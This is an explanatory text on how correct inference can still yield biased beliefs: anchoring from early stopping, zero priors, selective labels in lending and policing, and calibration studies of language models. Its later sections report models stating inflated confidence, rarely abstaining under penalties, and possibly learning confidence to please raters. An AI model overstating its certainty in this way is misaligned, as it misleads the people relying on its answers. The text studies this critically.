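A system can apply a correct rule to independent evidence and still end up with a biased belief. Sometimes the calculation stops before it reaches the answer or rules the answer out in advance. In other cases, the system's earlier decisions determine which outcomes it observes.

### Stopping before the answer

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two hypotheses, but the exact calculation is often impractical for a model with hundreds of variables. Many programs therefore start from a guess and improve it step by step. Suppose the correct value is 40, the program starts at 100, and each step closes 10% of the remaining gap. After ten steps the gap has shrunk from 60 to 60 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 21, so the estimate is 61. With the same evidence, a start of 0 would have given 26, so the estimate is anchored to the starting value.

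The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a widely used method of this kind. At each step the program proposes a small random change to its current value and accepts it if the new value is more probable given the evidence. If the new value is less probable, the program accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values' probabilities. For example, it accepts a value that is half as probable 50% of the time. In the long run it visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability, regardless of where it started. The early values are biased towards the starting point, so users normally discard them as "burn-in".

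Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argued that discarding the early samples can be a waste. They showed that an upper limit on the bias shrinks by a constant factor with each step, so the first steps bring most of the improvement, though every step takes the same time. A program should stop when the time for the next step outweighs the error it would remove. In the example, each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap. If the time for a step counts as much as 2 units of error, the program should stop after 11 steps, at about 59. In their simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of weights on time relative to error, whereas the usual advice is to run thousands.

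They offered this as an explanation of anchoring in people, which they call resource-rational because it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Someone who doesn't know how long Mars takes to orbit the sun may start from 365 days and adjust upwards. The model has one fitted parameter, the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error. Its predictions for six such questions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers. The fitted value rose from 0.18 to 0.31 when people also had to remember a string of letters. *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reports two later experiments that varied the penalties directly. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high.

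The argument justifies stopping early, but not starting from an irrelevant number. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had no good reason to start from a number produced by a wheel of fortune, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect, although it should have led them to take more steps before stopping.

By the same calculation, a machine with time to spare should take more steps. If each step is treated as equivalent to only 0.01 units of error, the program should take 61 steps, which brings it within 0.1 of the right answer. More steps are also worthwhile when an estimate will be reused. If a bank estimates a default rate overnight and applies it to 10,000 loans, it runs the steps once, but any error affects every loan. A ten-step limit that made sense for a split-second decision would be the wrong setting here. The program can't calculate the best stopping point directly, because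 it doesn't know how fast its estimate is approaching the right answer.

Some of the remaining bias may be harmless. When Lieder and colleagues simulated yes-or-no predictions, bias hardly reduced accuracy unless it pushed the estimate across 50%. Language models' estimates also shift towards numbers in their prompts, but none of this applies directly to them, because that shift may not come from cutting a calculation short.

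### Priors of zero

More steps or more data can't change a prior of zero. Seven independent fraud alerts, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, raise a prior of one in a million to 83% but leave a prior of zero at zero.

Few designers would deliberately enter a probability of zero, as the doctors in Zadeh's example did, but a zero can also come from training data. A fraud filter may have learned from 1,000 fraudulent messages, none of which contained the word "invoice". If it uses the observed frequency as the probability, it will give any message with that word no chance of being fraudulent, whatever else the message contains. The usual fix is to add two imaginary fraudulent messages, one with the word and one without, which raises the estimated probability of the word appearing in a fraudulent message to 1 in 1,002. If 5% of honest messages contain "invoice", the word then divides the odds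 of fraud by about 50. This is still strong evidence against fraud, but other words can outweigh it.

Rounding can also reduce a probability to zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't store a positive number much smaller than 10<sup>−324</sup>, so a program that multiplies 400 probabilities of 0.1 gets exactly zero. Adding logarithms instead avoids this. A hypothesis missing from a program's list also has a prior of zero, and that is harder to fix. If the only hypotheses are "honest payment" and "stolen card", the program must divide all the probability between them, even when the customer has been tricked into sending the money.

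### When the order of evidence matters

If a fact doesn't change, the order in which evidence about it arrives should not affect the conclusion, because Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same product in any order. MYCIN's original certainty factors were defined in a way that made the order matter, and it can also matter in programs that only approximate Bayes' rule.

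A particle filter stores a belief as a limited number of sample hypotheses, called particles. When evidence arrives, the program gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of that evidence under its hypothesis. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one, with heavier particles more likely to be copied. This concentrates computation on plausible hypotheses, but a hypothesis can lose its last particle, after which its probability stays at zero.

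Suppose ten particles are split evenly between "honest supplier" and "dishonest supplier". One report favours honesty by 9 to 1 and another favours dishonesty by 9 to 1, so the correct posterior is 50%. If the favourable report comes first, each of the ten resampled particles has a 10% chance of being "dishonest". The chance that none is "dishonest" is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, and in those runs the second report can't raise the probability of dishonesty above zero. Averaged over all runs, the final probability of dishonesty is 38%. If the unfavourable report comes first, it is 62%, so order alone gives the first report more influence.

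With 100 particles the two averages are about 49% and 51%. Adding particles helps less when a hypothesis consists of many unknown quantities, because even thousands of particles then cover the possibilities thinly. A program can also keep the weights and redraw less often. In this example, waiting until both reports are in gives exactly 50%, but over a long series of reports, delaying the redraw lets nearly all the weight collect on a few particles. Adding some fresh random particles at each step lets lost hypotheses return but makes the estimate noisier. If the supplier's honesty can change over time, later reports should count for more, so sensitivity to order is not necessarily an error.

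### The lender who stopped too soon

Confirmation bias can arise even when the arithmetic is exact. For example, a lender that gains 15 on each repaid loan and loses 85 on each default breaks even if 85% of borrowers repay. It stores its belief about the repayment rate as a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of repayments and defaults. It starts from Beta(9,1), as if it had already seen nine repayments and one default. Its first estimate is therefore 90%, which is above the break-even rate, so it lends.

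If the first borrower defaults, the estimate falls to 9/11, or 82%. The lender stops, sees no more outcomes, and keeps that estimate indefinitely, although the true rate is 95%. A first default on the second or third loan also brings the estimate below 85%, to 10/12 or 11/13. After three repayments, a single default leaves the estimate at 12/14, or 86%, and lending continues. The chance of a default among the first three loans is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. Including later clusters of defaults, the chance that the lender stops at some point is about 19%.

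The lender would correct an estimate that was too high. If the true repayment rate were 70%, it would keep lending, see defaults and lower its estimate. Only an estimate that is too low prevents the loans that would show it was wrong. Unlike a person with confirmation bias, the lender doesn't favour supporting evidence, but its wrong belief is just as unlikely to be corrected.

Whether stopping was a mistake depends on how much the lender values future loans. After the first default, each further loan has an expected loss of 3.2. Suppose the lender makes three more as a trial and stops unless all three borrowers repay. The trial's expected cost is about 9.5. The lender believes there is a 58% chance that all three will repay, after which its estimate would be 86% and each new loan would have an expected profit of 0.7. If each future loan counts for 1% less than the one before, those profits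 are worth about 40 before the trial starts, well above its cost. If each counts for 10% less, they are worth only 3, which is less than this trial costs.

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) worked out the best policy for lenders of this kind. A lender that values future profits less than present ones should start with a cut-off below the break-even rate and raise it towards that rate as outcomes accumulate. Even under this policy, the lender can stop lending for good, sometimes to borrowers who would have repaid. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always approve some applicants, whatever its current estimate.

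Wei's argument has the same form as the defence of anchoring, because in both, more information is not always worth gathering. It also has a similar gap, in that the calculation can be right for the lender and still leave out the people the lender turned away. Wei counts a refusal as costing nothing, because nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done.

### Selective labels

The selective-labels problem occurs when outcomes, or labels, are available to a system only for cases that received a particular decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

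D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met this problem as a student adviser to a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had lent and the model would have refused, but there were no records when the officers had refused and the model would have lent. Suppose the model would approve 1,000 people, of whom the officers approved 800, and 40 of those defaulted. The model's default rate could then be from 4%, if the other 200 would all have repaid, to 24%, if none would have.

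Retraining on new outcomes can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. Nine in ten applicants have one value of a feature, one in ten has the other, and all applicants repay. The first model happens to accept only the smaller group. Every outcome in the new training data is therefore a repayment by someone in that group, so retraining strengthens the link between that group's value and repayment as far as the model's settings allow. If the model's single weight is capped at 5, the retrained model eventually predicts a repayment rate of 0.7% for the larger group, although everyone in it repays. More loans don't help, because they all go to the same tenth of applicants.

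In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied insurers, who usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious. They proved that Bayes' rule stays valid under this selection, so an insurer can update as if it had picked claims at random, but its estimates may still never reach the true values. In their simulation, each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and both had a true weight of 1. The insurer began with weights of 2 and 1 and always investigated the claim with both features at their maximum. Because that claim reveals only the sum of the weights, the estimates settled on wrong values over 1,000 investigations.

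Exact inference from that starting belief leads to weights of about 1.5 and 0.5, which have the right sum. A claim with only the first feature gets a fraud probability of 82% when the right figure is 73%, and a claim with only the second gets 62%. In effect, the insurer stays anchored to its starting belief about the difference between the weights because no investigation ever tests it.

### Patrols that find what they look for

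The best-known case is predictive policing, in which software directs patrols using past crime records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was much more evenly spread. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

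To study feedback, the researchers assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those records back in. The predicted gap between targeted and other areas widened, which they called "selection bias meets confirmation bias". The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had issued. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus conceded the mechanism and disputed only whether it affects the product.

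*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent crimes recorded in district A, and black balls those recorded in district B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which district the only officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles on a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely in the long run, so there is a 20% chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

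If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B would reach 90% of the patrols only after about three trillion recorded crimes. It happens faster when the rates differ more or when old records are discarded. In simulations based on the Oakland data, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, the busiest district came to receive every patrol. Its fair share was 57% or 61%, depending on the district it was compared with.

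The result also depends on the aim, which Ensign and colleagues assume is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. A police chief who only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would send everyone to B, but the belief that A has no crime would still be false.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the urn formula gives district A 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. If A's crime rate is 5% and the other district's is 20%, A gets 13% of the patrols when it should get 20%. The distortion is larger when the districts differ more, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

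### Trying what the system would refuse

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) showed that data gathered under a wrong fixed cut-off may never correct it, whereas decision rules with some randomness can learn the best policy. In the simulation by Revelas and colleagues, the insurer found the true weights when it picked claims at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its predicted probability of fraud.

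Suppose the lender approves, as a trial, one in fifty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If 95% of them would repay, each trial loan has an expected profit of 10, and about 150 applications yield the three repayments needed to resume normal lending. If only 70% would repay, each trial loan has an expected loss of 15, so 1,000 applications cost the lender 300 on average. The lender has to choose how often to make trial loans before it knows which repayment rate is true.

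Testing options at random takes more cases as the number of options grows. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a test environment for debt-collection software, the program chooses at random in a small share of cases, picking one of four ways to contact the borrower and one of eleven discount ranges, for a total of 44 combinations. If a tenth of cases are random, each combination comes up on average once in 440 cases, so 100 trials of each take about 44,000 cases.

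Collecting missing outcomes sometimes puts people at risk without their consent. A court can hardly release defendants at random to see who reoffends. The border gate is an easier case because it lacks outcomes for travellers it has already accepted. It can send a random 1% of them to an officer, which takes a little time and puts nobody at risk.

### Correcting for what nobody saw

If a system records how likely it was to observe each case, it can correct the counts afterwards. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any day in either of two districts, and spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues discard each record with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols. This leaves about 9 crimes in each district and removes the bias, but discards 82 of the 100 records. When they filtered PredPol's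 inputs this way, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. Another option is to keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for each district. One extra crime in B then raises its total by 10.

Weighting cannot help a lender who has stopped lending altogether, because there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this situation, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

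Lenders often try to infer how refused applicants would have behaved, but the inference usually relies on a model trained on accepted ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) checked such methods against loans that a lender had approved at random and found only "modest potential" for better scores. Correcting the evaluation of a model helped more. Testing a model on accepted clients makes it look too accurate, and using a corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

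Valdrighi and colleagues use a more cautious method. For each refused applicant, the analyst states a range that must contain the true probability of repayment, and the program trains against the worst case within it. The possible error from each round of retraining is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of their ranges. If the lender refuses half of the applicants and the ranges are 0.4 wide, the product is 0.2, and narrowing the ranges to 0.1 cuts it to 0.05. A range from 0 to 1 is always valid but gives the weakest guarantee. A narrower range has to be based on outside knowledge or earlier loans to similar people, and the guarantee no longer holds if the range leaves out the true value.

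## Calibration studies: stated confidence against actual accuracy

A calibration study measures how overconfident a real system is by comparing the confidence attached to many answers with the share that were right. Algebra can show that a system will be overconfident if its sources overlap or its outcomes are missing, but not by how much. Researchers don't need to know how the system works, so they can use the same method on a face matcher and a language model.

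### Ten answers and three measures

Suppose a bank's software answers ten questions about customers' accounts, five easy and five hard, and gives each answer a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5.

| | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.5 | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Hard questions | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| All ten | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

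A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. In this two-point diagram, the software is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.9, so that point lies below the diagonal, which means overconfidence. At 0.5 it is right 60% of the time, so that point lies above the diagonal, which means underconfidence.

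Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts the answers into bands of confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. Here

ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped into bands. If all ten answers are in a single band, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. Small samples also inflate the ECE. With five answers in each band, accuracy can't be exactly 90% or 50%, so even perfectly calibrated software would have an ECE of at least 0.10 with these two bands.

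The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01, a wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 adds 0.25. With four right answers and one wrong one at 0.9, and five answers at 0.5, the score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 0.21. Lower is better, and reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers into confidence bands, but it combines calibration with how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Software that stated 0.7 every time would also score 0.21, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

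Across all ten questions, the software's mean confidence equals its accuracy. It is overconfident by 0.26 on the hard questions and underconfident by the same amount on the easy ones. A department that sent it only hard questions would be relying on an overconfident system, even though its confidence matches its accuracy on average.

Calibration measures can't be used to judge a single decision. A calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, so a single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

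### How training changes calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that deep networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated and tended to be overconfident. Training helps to explain this, because a network that already labels every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. It is then just as confident on new examples, some of which it gets wrong.

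Language models start out better calibrated because of how they are pretrained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it incurs a heavy loss when it gives a low probability to what follows. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two charts of these results.

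Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), whose developers release a version from each stage of training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was on average 9 percentage points higher after training on people's or other models' preferences than after the earlier training on example answers. Moon compared released models without controlling how they were trained, so other differences between the stages may have contributed.

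### Models tested in 2026

One study found a large gap between confidence and accuracy in research mathematics. In August 2026, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 0.5 every time.

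Part of this gap may come from how the list was made. If the model's estimates contain random errors, a list of problems it rated above 0.5 will include a disproportionate share of those it rated too highly.

The estimates were still useful for ranking. Khaitan and colleagues calculated a 71% probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random estimates would give 50%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-rated ones, but should expect a lower success rate than the model stated.

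*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models from six companies on everyday office work, using 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, each asked three times. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer when it had only the relevant documents. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably too wide. Confident errors remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried, but their number varied considerably.

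In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the results.

| Study | Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol | Document questions | 98.5% | 82.9% |
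| Sánchez | Fable 5 | Document questions | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol | Chart reading | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Sánchez | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chart reading | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Michael and colleagues | Eleven models of 2024 and 2025 | Six question sets | 88% | 79% |

Models also differ widely on the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Random guessing at a stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain.

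A quarter of these questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually stated 25% confidence on these, the chance rate for four options, but were right more often than that. They were therefore underconfident, which leads to some unnecessary checks but few missed errors.

The ranking that Khaitan and colleagues found doesn't hold for every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher for wrong answers. On a task like that, even having a person check the least confident answers would not help.

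### Hard questions and narrow ranges

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% on both chart reading and document questions, although its accuracy was 14 points lower on the document questions than on the charts. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and people can be underconfident on easy questions.

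Any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce this effect, even without a separate tendency toward overconfidence on hard questions. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on easy questions to 50% on hard ones, while stated confidence falls only from 85% to 65%. The system is underconfident by 5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and the age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can check each stated confidence against it, which an ordinary right-or-wrong question doesn't allow.

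| Margin allowed around the guess | Mean stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The first row is the closest match in these studies to the overly narrow ranges that people give for unknown quantities. If deaths were spread evenly over nearby ages, a range with a true 34% chance of being right would need to be about three and a half times as wide. But the models didn't choose the ranges themselves, and they were underconfident with the widest margin, so this result is stronger evidence for the hard–easy effect than for a general habit of giving narrow ranges.

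The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. The reasoning models had a mean confidence of 53.5% and an actual accuracy of 54.2%, while the chat models had a mean confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the chat models and by fewer than 2 in the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, was the worst calibrated, with a mean confidence of 80% in guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. Because calibration differs this much between models, any general claim that language models are overconfident should specify the model and date.

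### Token probabilities and confidence in words

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a model answering a four-option question gives "A" 0.60, the other three answer letters 0.20 in total, and all other tokens 0.20, its confidence in A is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

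Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Token probabilities tended to be higher, while stated confidence was about as well calibrated and often slightly better. They point out that the comparison is flawed because the models reasoned in writing first, and after a line such as "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow whether or not C is right. A token probability measures how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

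Confidence is also harder to measure in free-form answers, because a model can divide its probability among several wordings of the same fact. Moon avoided this problem by showing the model its own answer in a new conversation, asking whether it was correct, and reading the probabilities of the two possible replies.

Stated confidence is coarser than token probability. The chat models in Michael and colleagues' study stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, whereas fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% states 95% both for an answer with a 93% chance of being correct and for one with a 97% chance, although only the second should pass a 95% verification threshold. Turner's *AI Models Can Forget, Doubt, and Overreact, Google Study Finds* reports that stated confidence also shifts when models receive advice. However, stated confidence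 can be used with commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure can complement each other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the two in four models. Stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. But each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

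### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary tests encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they tend to keep models that answer every question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only a little.

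They propose subtracting *L* points for a wrong answer and stating the rule in the question. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 makes the threshold 0.75, and a penalty of 9 makes it 0.90. This is the same as the verification threshold, except that the alternative to answering is saying "I don't know" instead of checking.

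Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. They had GPT-5 answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so it would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard. With one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

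Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining creates the errors that scoring helps to preserve. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it has hardly seen. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model will make errors on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% wrong.

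Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer continues text and, in their view, has no internal record of what it has learned, so no reward can train it to abstain at the right times. As evidence they cite their own experiments, in which an external program stopped every false answer by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking any that failed.

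This shows that external checks can work, but it doesn't rule out that incentives can work too. Errors that persist in a base model don't settle the question either, because Kalai and colleagues also predict them. The calibration of pretrained GPT-4 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's ability to rank the conjectures also conflict with the claim that models have no usable information about their own errors.

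Telling models the penalty for wrong answers often fails to produce the right behaviour. Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100 points.

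Wang and colleagues then applied the rational rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark, this raised GPT-5-mini's score under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for refusing every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

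In Moon's small models, the wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the instruction's wording rather than the model's assessment of risk.

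The guessing argument also leaves part of overconfidence unexplained. Accuracy scoring rewards a model for answering, but not for stating high confidence. A model that answered every question and marked its wild guesses "10% sure" would lose no points on a standard benchmark. Michael and colleagues mention another possible cause. Raters may prefer confident answers, so that training on their ratings teaches confidence directly.

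Calibration data can't show why a model's stated confidence differs from its measured accuracy. A model that states 98% confidence and is marked right 83% of the time may have learned to please its raters, ignored a base rate or counted the same evidence twice. A faulty grader can also produce the same figures. Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed. Training that rewards calibrated answers comes closer to such an experiment.

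### Temperature scaling

An operator can correct a model's confidence without knowing why that confidence is wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) names temperature scaling and conformal prediction as methods that do this from outside the model.

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw scores, or logits, by a single number *T*, the temperature, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. A value above 1 lowers the confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. The operator chooses the *T* that gives the true labels the highest probability overall on a set of labelled cases not used in training, then uses the same *T* for every new case.

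With two possible answers, dividing the logits by *T* is the same as taking the *T*th root of the odds. The face matcher at the border gate assigned a probability of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1, to matches that were right 90% of the time, or 9 to 1. A temperature of 1.77 lowers the odds from 49 to 1 to 9 to 1. After scaling, a match needs a raw probability of about 0.995 to pass the gate's threshold of 0.95.

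The method never changes which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. The probabilities may still be miscalibrated, because one number can't correct different errors at different confidence levels. If the bank's ten questions had been yes-or-no questions, a temperature of about 1.6 would have lowered 0.9 to the correct 0.8. But no temperature could have raised 0.5 to 0.6, because temperature scaling takes a root of the odds, and any root of even odds is still even.

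The fit also depends on the population. If the odds that a traveller is an impostor double while the camera works as before, the odds that a match is right fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The probability that it is right therefore drops from 90% to 82%, but the scaled matcher still outputs 0.90.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability. Suppose the bank sorts payments into "honest", "stolen card" and "customer tricked into paying", and wants the set to contain the true category at least 90% of the time. It sets aside 99 payments whose true category it knows. It scores each payment as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true category, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then takes the 90th-lowest score as the cut-off.

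For each new payment, if the cut-off is 0.70, the program lists every category with a probability of at least 0.30. A payment with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 gets the single label "honest". One with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets "honest or stolen card", so the bank knows to look further.

If the new payment comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the set contains the true category. This guarantee holds however overconfident the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces larger sets. The method also works for numerical predictions. If the score is the size of the error in a predicted age at death, the cut-off is the margin needed for 90% coverage, and using it corrects ranges that are too narrow.

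Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If one payment in six is hard, sets that contain the right category for 98% of easy payments and 50% of hard ones still have 90% coverage overall. If fraudsters then change their methods and half of all payments become hard, coverage falls to 74%, and the program's output doesn't show the drop.

Moon tested a real case of such a change by correcting the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and using the corrected confidence to decide which questions they should answer in another set, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, this method scored lower than telling the models that they could abstain. With labels from the test questions themselves, the method had clearly beaten that instruction at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain.

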